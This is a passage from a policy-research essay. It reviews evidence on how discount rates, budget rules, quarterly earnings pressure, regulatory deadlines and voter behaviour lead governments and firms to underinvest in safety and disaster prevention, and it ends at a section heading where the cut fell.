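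The British cut, from 3.5 to 3 percent, is much smaller. It raises the value of a benefit 30 years away by 16 percent. If all the costs come at the start, a project with benefits that far away that failed the cost-benefit test at the old rate would pass at the new one only if its benefits were already worth at least 86 percent of its costs. For a barrier that yields equal benefits each year for 60 years, the review's schedule would raise the value of those benefits by about 11 percent. Preparedness programmes would gain more if officials used the special rate of 1.5 percent, which raises the value of a benefit 30 years away by 80 percent compared with the old rate.

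Some countries' guidelines let officials adjust the discount rate to the riskiness of each project. Freeman and Groom understand that uptake has been "patchy at best", even in departments that would get a lower rate as a result. If high rates were the main obstacle to these departments' projects, one would expect more of them to make the adjustment.

#### Benefits that never enter the sum

A discount rate has no effect on a benefit that officials leave out of their analysis. In May 2025 the White House told American agencies to stop putting a money value on damage from greenhouse gases unless the law clearly required it. An agency that leaves this value out counts the climate benefit of a rule as zero, whether its discount rate is 2 or 7 percent.

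The regulatory budget that Trump introduced in 2025 has a similar effect. Agencies must offset the cost of new rules with savings from repealing old ones. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, applies a 7 percent discount rate to both, but points out that the rate favours neither, since either can come first. The harm that a safety rule prevents does not count as a saving, so a new safety rule uses up the budget however many lives it saves, though agencies may still have to weigh benefits in a separate analysis.

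#### Budgets with a ten-year window

When the US Congress considers a bill, the Congressional Budget Office usually estimates its effect on the federal budget over ten years. The office counts savings within that period in full, without discounting, and leaves later savings out of its main estimate.

Suppose the programme that costs 100 and averts a loss of 300 in 20 years would save the government the full 300 in disaster relief. Its ten-year score would still be a loss of 100. No change to Circular A-4 or A-94 would alter that score, because the short horizon is built into the scoring procedure. The score also leaves out savings to households and firms, because it covers only the government's own money.

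In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let the leaders of the budget committees request estimates for preventive health care covering two decades beyond the usual window, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. There is a reasonable case for the shorter window, because forecasts for year 25 are easy to manipulate and sponsors could promise distant savings to pay for spending now. This objection applies less to showing the later savings separately, with a range, than to using them to offset current spending.

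Annual budgets can stop work that has passed an appraisal. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US government handed out most of the protective masks in its emergency stockpile. It did not fully replace them over the next decade, while the stockpile's managers spent a limited yearly budget on drugs and vaccines against other threats. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, masks ran short. The managers had to choose among several useful kinds of protection, and a lower discount rate would not have given them more money.

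#### Projects that pass and still go unfunded

An appraisal can show that a project is worth its cost, but the budget may still be too small to pay for every such project. For flood defences in England, for example, rules introduced in 2011 meant that central government paid 5.56 pence for each pound of a scheme's general benefits, with higher payments for protecting homes. A scheme that protected only shops and farmland needed benefits of 18 times its cost to be fully funded by the grant. Otherwise, it needed local contributions or had to wait. Adding 11 percent to its benefits would have increased the grant slightly, but a scheme with benefits of three times its cost would still have received only a sixth of the money it needed.

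Similarly, no government has adopted Shulman and Thornley's package against global catastrophes, although on their assumptions it passes a cost-benefit test at a 7 percent discount rate, the highest American agencies use.

Ministers can also overrule a cost-benefit analysis, and where they ignore its results, a different discount rate cannot change their decisions. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), last updated in October 2026, advises decision-makers and does not make policy decisions. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) recorded complaints that officials relied too heavily on the ratio of benefits to costs, so the ratio does influence decisions in Britain. It has less influence in some other countries. In a 2015 study of road building, Jonas Eliasson and colleagues found that the ratio had no detectable effect on which projects Norway's government chose. In Sweden, it strongly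 influenced civil servants' choices but only weakly influenced politicians' choices.

#### Before and after a change of rate

The best test of a discount rate's effect would compare the projects that governments approved before and after the rate changed, with everything else held constant. Such evidence is scarce, and in the obvious cases other things changed too. When Britain cut its discount rate from 6 to 3.5 percent in 2003, the Treasury also told officials to add allowances for optimistic cost estimates, which made many projects look worse. Ministers were also already raising public investment for other reasons.

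According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the 2023 US revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. Agencies therefore had barely a month to complete ordinary rules under the 2 percent rate.

Britain's cut in 2026 may be more informative. The Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which lists the values that officials use to appraise roads and railways, announced forthcoming changes to its discount rates in November 2026. Researchers could recalculate earlier appraisals at the new rate, identify the projects that would have moved from fail to pass, and see whether similar projects now get money. They would have to allow for the February 2026 rewrite of the *Green Book*. According to the Greater London Authority's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*,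 officials using the new edition should not judge value for money by a single headline figure, which could change decisions even if the rate had stayed at 3.5 percent.

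## Company records on safety and short-term pressure

Unlike governments, companies seldom publish a discount rate, so researchers look at what firms fund, what they cut when profits are weak, and how many people get hurt. Much of this research covers publicly traded firms, which in the United States report profits quarterly to investors who can sell immediately. Nobody assigned the firms at random to more or less short-term pressure, so it is hard to tell what caused what.

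### Cutting what investors cannot see

Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers may cut useful spending to raise this year's profit even if investors know about the cut and the share price does not rise. Many economists used to doubt that a stock market could make managers short-sighted, because a manager seems to gain nothing from such a cut.

In Stein's model, investors see a firm's earnings but not how managers produced them. For each extra dollar of earnings today, investors raise their forecast of every later year's earnings by a fraction α. A manager can add to today's earnings by skipping an investment, which lowers next year's earnings by more than the amount saved. The manager also plans to sell a fraction π of their own shares at today's price. If investors discount at a rate r, the manager skips every hidden investment with a return below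 R, where

1 + R = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

A manager with no shares to sell makes every investment that returns more than r. If r is 10 percent, π is 5 percent and α is 0.2, a manager who does have shares to sell skips anything that returns less than 27 percent.

Investors expect the cut and mark reported earnings down to allow for it. But a manager who stopped cutting would suffer the same markdown, and the firm would look worse than it really is. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The neglect arises because the manager will sell some shares before the loss appears, and so has a short decision horizon, and because investors cannot see whether the manager has made the cut. It does not depend on anyone in the model having an unusual time preference.

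Managers in this position keep funding a new factory, which investors can easily identify, and cut spending that looks like an ordinary running cost. Stein's examples are customer service and low prices that win market share. Inspections, maintenance and safety training also fit the description. The model also implies that the pressure is weak at young firms whose current earnings are a poor guide to their future. If unprofitable AI developers have shortened their safety tests, pressure to raise quarterly earnings is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

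Stein warned that the theory would be hard to test because accounts do not separately show the spending most at risk. Surveys cited in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* found that firms demand higher returns from new projects than their capital costs them, as the theory predicts. But firms might also do this because staff tend to be too optimistic about the projects they propose.

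### What finance chiefs said they would give up

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance chiefs what their company might do if it was about to miss its quarterly earnings target. Executives from 401 American firms responded, about one in ten of those approached. At listed firms, 80 percent agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent that it might delay a new project even if that meant a small loss in value. Only 8 percent said it might change its accounting assumptions.

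Another question described a project that would return 16 percent at a firm whose capital cost 12 percent. Analysts were forecasting earnings of $1.90 a share for the quarter, and in every case taking on the project would reduce earnings by ten cents a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
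| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The drop from 80 to 59 percent suggests that many firms would give up a good investment to avoid missing the forecast. The last row is harder to explain. A firm already 50 cents short would miss the forecast with or without the project, yet its finance chief was even less likely to approve it, which surprised Graham and colleagues. Some of the reluctance may simply be about spending money in a bad quarter.

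The answers from 46 privately owned firms also make it harder to blame the stock market. Eighty-six percent of their finance chiefs said the firm might cut discretionary spending, and their average chance of approving the project fell from 79 to 63 percent when it meant missing the target. Banks may put pressure on these firms instead. About 70 percent of the private firms said that meeting earnings targets helped them avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 27 percent of listed firms.

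*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) describes a real example from one executive. The firm had four very valuable long-term projects and enough capital for all of them, but it pursued only two because the finance chief was worried about the next few quarters' targets. The survey itself records what executives said they might do. It also grouped maintenance with advertising, so executives who would cut only advertising would also have agreed. The 80 percent figure is therefore not the share of firms that would cut safety work.

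### Cancer drugs that take longer to test

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines how delay itself affects investment in research. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how long a project would have taken if no firm ever started it. In cancer research, however, patients' expected survival gives an indication. A company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer when patients can expect to survive for many years. A private firm paid for a 3-year trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in men with early prostate cancer.

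The three economists matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 8.7 percent fewer trials. The pattern remained after they adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life lost. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, while only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

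Budish and colleagues provide good evidence that the length of a trial affects whether anyone runs it. They looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept changes in blood counts and similar measures as evidence that a drug works, so trials can be short even when patients survive for a long time. They found no shortage of trials where survival was longer, which makes it less likely that early cancers simply offer fewer promising ideas.

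Even a perfectly patient society would prefer a cure that arrives sooner, so running fewer trials where patients survive longer does not by itself show neglect. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funders. Both ran fewer trials where survival was longer, but the decline was steeper for private funders. The comparison may exaggerate firms' bias if public funders deliberately pay for trials that firms avoid. About half of the trials also had no recorded sponsor.

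*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes the result, citing the many trials that companies sponsor for breast and prostate cancer, which patients often survive for years. But those cancers are also very common, so market size could explain the trials.

#### Patents or impatience?

Patents give even a company that plans for the long term a reason to avoid long trials. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin. If a company files just as a trial starts, it has 17 years to sell the drug without competition after a 3-year trial, but only 2 after an 18-year trial.

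Budish and colleagues' model separates this effect from impatience. Let T be the length of the patent and t the years from invention to sale. Let δ be society's yearly discount factor for the drug, which also allows for the chance that something better replaces it. A firm that is more impatient than society multiplies this by a further factor η, which is below 1. The value to society of the drug's useful life is then worth more than the firm's years of exclusive sales, which make up a fraction

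(1 − δ) / (1 − ηδ) × (η^t − η^T × δ^(T − t))

The table shows this fraction when δ is 0.95 and an impatient firm has an η of 0.95.

| What shortens the firm's view | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patent only | 58% | 10% |
| Impatience only | 44% | 20% |
| Both | 36% | 4% |

With these numbers, the patent reduces the incentive to run the long trial more than impatience does. American law lessens the patent's effect by adding half a year of patent life for each year of trials, up to five years, which would raise the 10 percent to 30 percent. If the firm were more impatient, its impatience would matter more relative to the patent.

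Budish and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes, patent timing and company impatience, can be separated in their model but not in their data. Starting the patent when the drug goes on sale would eliminate underinvestment by a patient firm but only reduce it for an impatient one. Reliable early signs that a drug works would help in either case, because they would shorten the wait before it can be sold.

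Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long clinical trials. According to Williams (2019), in *What inventions are we missing?*, the estimate is based on a difference of 1.07 years of life per patient between survival improvements in blood cancers and in other cancers. It includes the benefit that any funder would get from faster trials, even one willing to wait for results, so it does not measure the loss of life from corporate impatience alone.

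Some useful research would be unprofitable for a private firm however long the patent lasted. Budish and colleagues give the example of a trial of whether a particular kind of exercise prevents heart disease. Anyone could use the result, so the firm could not charge for it. Much safety research has the same problem.

### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

If managers cut hidden spending to reach a target, workers may be among those harmed. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury records from American workplaces with their owners' profits. They focused on firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts, because many of them had probably strained to do so.

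OHS Insider, a workplace-safety publication, reports that about one in 24 workers was injured or fell ill at firms that met or narrowly beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The difference is nearly 5 cases per 1,000 workers. After allowing for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated the increase at 5 to 15 percent. Their sample covered 868 firms and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

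The extra injuries at firms that only just reached their forecasts probably did not come from a busy year raising both profits and accidents, because firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have more injuries. The firms that only just reached theirs also had heavier workloads and unusually large cuts in discretionary spending, which fits the explanation that managers were holding down costs. The study cannot prove this explanation, because managers do not record why they cut a budget and some firms reach their forecasts by luck.

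Most of these injuries happened in the same year as the pressure, so they show that managers will accept more harm to workers for a better quarter, but not how managers treat a benefit decades away. The link between pressure and injuries was stronger where few workers belonged to a union and where an employer's insurance premiums depended less on its own injury record. Part of the explanation therefore seems to be that the harm falls on workers rather than on the employer.

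Attention from the stock market can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, especially where unions or internal oversight are weak. Managers at those firms are also more likely to discuss safety when they present their results. The same analysts whose forecasts can tempt managers to cut corners on safety can also ask questions that make this harder to hide.

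### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Regulators face short-term pressure too. Under a system that Congress set up in 1992, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which promises to decide on most applications by a deadline. By 2008 the deadline was ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one. No law compels the agency to meet the deadlines, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts that critics had warned the fees would make the agency too dependent on the industry.

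In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that 14 percent of 97 drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of 216 others, according to MM+M, a trade magazine. One of the drugs approved at the deadline was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

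Relias Media's *News Briefs* reports that drugs that missed their review deadlines had fewer problems than those approved just in time. This makes it more likely that haste was to blame. Drugs with doubtful evidence might take longer to review and also cause more harm later, but if that explained the problems, the drugs that missed their deadlines should have had the worst records.

The percentages come from only about 20 drugs with serious problems, so a few errors in the data could change the result. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors, and that the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected them. Carpenter and his colleagues reanalysed the data and stood by their conclusion. I would treat the study as a reason to look for deadline effects elsewhere, not as a reliable measure of their size.

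Slower reviews also harm patients waiting for a drug that works, and the comparison leaves them out. Carpenter and his colleagues argued for more staff and less reliance on deadlines, not for slower reviews, and said this approach would be as efficient and less risky, according to Psychiatric Times.

### When ownership changes

If quarterly reporting makes workplaces more dangerous, they should become safer when a firm leaves the stock market. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and colleagues (2021) studied American firms bought by private equity funds, which buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt and usually aim to sell them within several years. Injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent after the buyouts, according to the University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, and safety inspectors found fewer violations.

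The fall in injuries after buyouts did not come from firms cutting their most dangerous jobs, because job losses were concentrated at workplaces with relatively low risks. A lack of cash also seems an unlikely cause of the earlier injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that firms have to pay for safety out of profits or borrowed money, just as they do for machinery. Buyouts usually add debt, so they should have left less money for safety.

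In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell after a buyout only if the firm had previously been listed on the stock market, and they linked the fall to relief from short-term market pressure. This supports Stein's mechanism but fits less well with the idea that owners are careful because they have a long decision horizon. A fund that intends to sell in five years has a short horizon, but it can still profit from safety if the next buyer values it, and firms with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market.

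Private equity has a worse safety record where the next buyer has less reason to care about safety. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta and colleagues found that private equity ownership of American nursing homes raised the death rate of short-stay patients by about 11 percent. When a worker is injured, the employer faces higher insurance premiums and lost time, but a nursing home may lose little by providing worse care if patients' families cannot see the difference. The industries differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that who bears the losses from harm can matter more than how long the owner plans to keep the company.

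Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety deteriorated when coal mines passed from private to listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. The decline was concentrated where shareholders probably found it hardest to see what managers were doing, as Stein's model would predict, and where the previous private owner had strong local ties. An owner who lives near the mine may care about the miners for reasons unrelated to earnings reports.

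#### Do listed firms invest less?

Evidence on investment in general is more divided. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared similar listed and private American firms and found that the listed ones invested substantially less, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. But Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021), using corporate tax returns that cover a more representative set of firms, found that listed firms invested more, particularly in research. They also found that firms shifted investment away from research when they left the stock market.

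Both could be right about different kinds of spending. Selling shares lets a firm raise money for risky research that a bank would not finance. Investors can see the research budget in the accounts, but they cannot easily see when a firm skips an inspection. A listed firm might therefore spend more on research and less on maintenance, and its total investment would then be a poor measure of its safety.

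### From common injuries to rare disasters

A large employer has enough injuries to learn from them. With 10,000 workers and an injury rate of one in 27, it would have about 370 cases a year, and an alert manager could notice a 10 percent increase, or 37 more cases. But suppose that cutting maintenance doubles each firm's yearly chance of a disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Among 100 such firms, the expected number of disasters over ten years would rise from one to two, which is too small a difference to show that the cuts had any effect.

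Employers also pay part of the cost of an injury, but a disaster can cost more than the firm is worth. If an accident would do $100 billion of damage, a safety programme that lowers its yearly chance by 1 in 1,000 is worth $100 million a year to society. Shareholders in a firm worth $10 billion cannot lose more than that, so the programme is worth at most $10 million a year to them, however patient they are.

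The studies are more useful for understanding how cuts happen than for estimating how large they would be. Cuts to work that prevents rare disasters are even harder to notice than cuts to work that prevents injuries, because the effects may not appear for decades. Recalls and buyouts correct some mistakes after the harm has begun, but that is too late if the first accident is catastrophic.

A good injury record can be misleading. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that its American refineries were adequately protected against fires and explosions.

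## Election evidence on spending to prevent disasters

Voters who judge a government have much the same difficulty as shareholders who judge a manager. After a hurricane they can see relief cheques arrive, but they cannot see the damage that a levee prevented. Political scientists have therefore asked whether voters reward relief, which helps victims after a disaster, more than prevention, which reduces the damage beforehand. (Many of the studies call prevention "preparedness".)

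### Votes and federal money in American counties

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending with presidential votes across more than 3,000 American counties. It covers the five elections from 1988 to 2004 and counts the money each county received in the three years before each election. Relief included grants to families and payments to farmers who had lost crops. Prevention included flood control, coastal protection and training for firefighters. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on prevention, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

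In simplified form, their equation is

V = b₁ × damage + b₂ × relief + b₃ × prevention + b₄ × V₋₁ + county + year

V is the percentage of a county's vote that went to the president's party, and V₋₁ is the percentage at the previous election. The county term accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, and the year term accounts for national conditions, such as the state of the economy. The coefficients b₂ and b₃ therefore measure whether the president's party does better than usual in a county that has received more money than usual. Damage and spending enter as ln(1 + dollars per person), which keeps a few very large payments from dominating the result.

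In a version that also allows for earlier prevention spending, b₂ is 0.454. If relief rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points

Healy and Malhotra estimate that it takes about $27,000 of disaster relief spending to win one extra vote. Their coefficient for prevention spending (b₃) is −0.136, which is not statistically different from zero. Given the margin of error, voters might reward prevention spending at most about 15 percent as strongly as relief spending.

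That margin accounts only for chance, and the data have other weaknesses. In the three years before the 2000 election, prevention spending came to $1.59 per person, compared with $34.50 for relief. Across all five elections, about two-thirds of the county records show no prevention spending. Many voters therefore had little prevention spending to notice, although Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward larger projects either.

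Counties received 1.8 percent more disaster relief for each extra percentage point that the president's party had won there at the previous election. Healy and Malhotra adjust for the previous result, but they cannot rule out that administrations send relief to places where they already expect to gain votes. Relief also does not always help the party in power. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Most of the news coverage had been about the mishandled rescue.

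### What a dollar of prevention saves

Healy and Malhotra used the same counties to estimate how much prevention saves, since voters would be right to ignore it if it did not work. They found that 1 percent more prevention spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so that reduction is worth about $49.4 million. One percent of prevention spending over two cycles was about $6.7 million, so each extra dollar saved about $7.37.

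Flood defences go on working after one cycle, but they wear out and their later benefits need discounting. Healy and Malhotra assume an interest rate of 4 percent a year, which comes to about 17 percent over four years, and wear of 6 percent a year, which comes to about 26 percent. The value of all future savings is then

7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

This figure is much less certain than its frequent use in later studies suggests. The margin of error in the damage estimate alone gives a range from about $3 to $28, though prevention is worth its cost throughout that range. The figure is also an average across projects that governments chose to fund, and the best project they turned down would probably save less.

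Prevention is still worthwhile at a higher discount rate. At 7 percent, the estimated benefit of a dollar spent on prevention falls from $15 to about $11. On the central estimate, a voter would have to discount the future at about 60 percent a year before that benefit was worth less than the dollar spent. Much of the benefit arrives within a few years, so supporting this spending takes less patience than supporting work on a danger fifty years away.

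### Are voters impatient?

Governments might spend too little on prevention because voters are impatient or cannot see what prevention achieves, or because politicians expect to leave office before the benefit arrives or misjudge what voters want. Healy and Malhotra called voters "myopic", but voter impatience explains their results poorly.

They checked whether voters rewarded prevention projects that the government started and finished within one presidential term, and found that voters did not. They also found that relief paid in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief paid over three years, so voters were not just responding to the most recent payments. Neither check shows whether voters discount later benefits, because a levee finished within one term still provides most of its protection after that term.

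Relief that went directly to individuals won votes (a coefficient of about 0.52), but relief that went to whole communities, for work such as clearing debris, did not (−0.05). Clearing debris helps people within weeks, so impatience cannot explain why voters didn't reward it. Part of the apparent preference for relief over prevention may be a preference for personal payments over shared benefits. Only 0.4 percent of prevention spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded prevention that came to them personally.

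In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how patient they were, how they would divide $100 million between disaster prevention and relief, and how strongly they supported a proposed flood dam. People who described themselves as very patient gave prevention about $2 million more than the least patient did, and their support for the dam was 6 to 7 points higher on a scale from 10 to 100. Patience therefore matters somewhat, but it cannot explain actual budgets. The median respondent who received no extra information gave prevention 48 percent of the money, while the federal government gave it 6 percent in Healy and Malhotra's data.

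### When voters distrust the people who build

Even patient voters may have good reason to punish a politician who spends on prevention. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) modelled voters who do not know how likely a disaster is or whether their politicians are honest. A corrupt politician can profit from prevention contracts and will sign them whether or not the public needs the work.

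In a simplified example, 20 out of 100 politicians are corrupt and always build a levee. The other 80 are honest and build only when their district needs one, which is 40 percent of the time. On average 52 politicians build, 20 corrupt and 32 honest, so a politician who builds has a 38 percent chance of being corrupt, compared with 20 percent for an untried replacement. Voters therefore do better by replacing a politician who builds, even though most who build are honest. Honest politicians who want to keep their jobs will then leave some necessary levees unbuilt.

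In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters know they are getting too little prevention but still re-elect incumbents at very high rates. These voters need a way to tell useful projects from wasteful ones, such as an independent assessment that politicians cannot influence. Making them more patient would not solve the problem.

*Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023) reports an experiment in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. Respondents chose between two imaginary candidates for parliament. Hartmann randomly varied each candidate's prevention and relief efforts and whether those efforts had worked. Respondents rewarded relief efforts more than prevention efforts, but they valued successful prevention about as much as successful relief. They also became more willing to reward prevention efforts after seeing them succeed repeatedly over six rounds.

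Hartmann found no evidence that corruption explained the low expectations. The result therefore supports Gailmard and Patty's general point, that voters can ignore prevention without being short-sighted, more than it supports their specific mechanism. In real elections, voters seldom get a reliable statement that a measure worked, so a programme that prevents a lot of damage may still win few votes.

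### Support in surveys and referendums

Voting records show what voters reward, which may differ from what they want. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 about what they wanted. In 2021, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

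These answers were fairly stable. Gilens and colleagues showed each person nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in random order. Support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 on a 0-to-1 scale among people who had read only the reasons for prevention, and 0.72 among those who had read both lists. The equivalent figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, which is some evidence against Gailmard and Patty's mechanism in the United States.

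Before the researchers mentioned prevention, they asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending. Thirty percent brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33 percent who brought up relief, so the survey did not simply give people the idea. The pandemic may have raised support a little, since support for more prevention spending fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, but people still clearly preferred prevention to relief.

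Gilens and colleagues also described an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions, the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief. Across the whole scale of voting intentions, prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as relief did.

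This result and Healy and Malhotra's can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Every survey respondent was told what the governor had done about prevention, whereas few voters in a presidential election know how much their county received for flood control. Voters also have to weigh prevention against the economy, wars and everything else the president has done. The survey shows how people might vote if they knew about prevention and thought about it.

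Respondents also paid no real tax, so their stated support may differ from how they would vote, and opinion polls on AI call for the same caution. Referendums are a better test because people who approve a measure have to pay for it. Gilens and colleagues found 11 statewide referendums from 1990 to 2022 in which legislators asked voters to approve spending on disaster prevention alone. Voters approved nine, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. With only 11 cases, one more defeat would have removed the difference. Legislators may also have waited until a measure was likely to pass, sometimes just after a disaster.

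More recent votes fit the pattern. The Daily Climate's *Climate ballot measures gain support despite political tensions* reports that voters approved a $10 billion bond for climate resilience in California and a dedicated fund in Honolulu. Referendums have an advantage over ordinary elections because people decide a single question and the result binds everyone, much as it does when players vote in the Intergenerational Goods Game.

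One earlier Californian vote suggests that people will also pay to protect others. In 2006, 64 percent of voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, most of it for levees in the Central Valley. In Los Angeles County, which would gain little from those levees, 67 percent voted in favour. Supporters had reminded voters of Hurricane Katrina, which had struck the year before. Such reminders may not work for long. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters there named them as the top concern. The two questions differed, but that probably does not explain the whole drop.

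### Making prevention visible

If voters overlook prevention because they know too little about it, telling them more should change their minds. Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of their respondents that more investment could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount they gave to prevention from $44.4 million to $49.7 million. The increase was more than twice the difference between the amounts given by the most and least patient people. Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, is less convinced that voters need such figures. He said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that people can work out the value of prevention from their own experience.

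Information about cost had a modest effect on support. Bechtel and Mannino described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, and varied its price. Average support was 62.9 on their scale when the dam cost $14 million and 67.6 when it cost $2 million. Such a small response to a sevenfold difference in price suggests that most people were not doing a cost-benefit calculation.

Trexler and Mullin (2024) tested a more realistic source of information in *Local News Reporting and Mass Attitudes on Infrastructure Investment*. They showed 3,310 Americans a newspaper article about an imaginary city with an ageing dam or ageing sewers. The mayor opposed a repair bond that would cost the average homeowner $40 a year, and a challenger supported it. Some participants read only a brief report on the election. Others also read that city leaders had ignored years of warnings, that a similar failure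 had just happened, or both.

About 60 percent of those who read only the brief report leaned towards the challenger. The fuller articles raised this share by 7 to 9 percentage points in the dam story and 6 to 12 in the sewer story. An account of the mayor's neglect raised support for the dam bond from 70 to about 78 percent, but the fuller articles had no clear effect on support for the sewer bond, which started at 76 percent. Republicans responded at least as strongly as others.

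Reporting can therefore create a penalty for neglect before anything goes wrong. However, everyone in the experiment had to read the article, and they heard the mayor's side only in a short quotation. Outside the experiment, readers may skip the story, or their newspaper may have no one left to write it. Trexler and Mullin cite figures showing that American newspapers have lost 56 percent of their newsroom jobs since 2008.

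#### Programmes that people can see

Prevention may win votes when it reaches households directly. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a programme in Mexico City that helped households cope with water shortages. They compared how votes changed in neighbourhoods that received it and in similar ones that did not. The governing party gained support in both the presidential election and the election for head of the city government. The researchers suggest that the programme made people less dependent on inadequate water sources, so voters could notice a benefit without waiting for a severe drought.

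Visible programmes do not always win votes. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* covers Californian areas where the state temporarily barred insurers from dropping homeowners exposed to wildfires. Incumbents gained no votes on average, but they gained modestly where insurance problems had been limited, perhaps because the measure seemed adequate there. The ban also kept people insured but did not make their homes less likely to burn down, so it was not prevention in the way a levee is.

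In the late 1990s, an American programme called Project Impact gave selected communities up to $1 million each and involved local businesses and residents in disaster planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats' vote shifted 1.9 points more in their favour in counties with the programme than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only a hint, because the selected communities may have differed in other ways. The result is consistent with the idea that voters reward prevention when they take part in it.

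#### Does experience of disaster help?

Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had suffered in a disaster, or who lived in counties with more damage or injuries, did not give prevention a larger share of the budget. These people may have learned that disasters are terrible without learning which policies reduce the damage.

People may respond differently to a lasting threat. In *Rising seas, rising concerns*, Reny, Reeves and Christenson (2026) used surveys of hundreds of thousands of people and voting returns from nearly 30,000 precincts, and found that long-term exposure to rising sea levels is associated with people's opinions and behaviour on global warming. Global warming is a broader subject than prevention budgets, and people with particular views may also choose to live on the coast.

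Even Americans who have never suffered a flood have seen many on the news. In 95 percent of Healy and Malhotra's county records, at least one event had caused $50,000 or more in damage within three years. Voters know roughly what a flood does and can compare places with and without defences. They can't do this for a new technology that has not yet caused a major accident, so they may be less willing to pay for protection against it than their support for levees suggests.

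### What politicians believe and how long they stay

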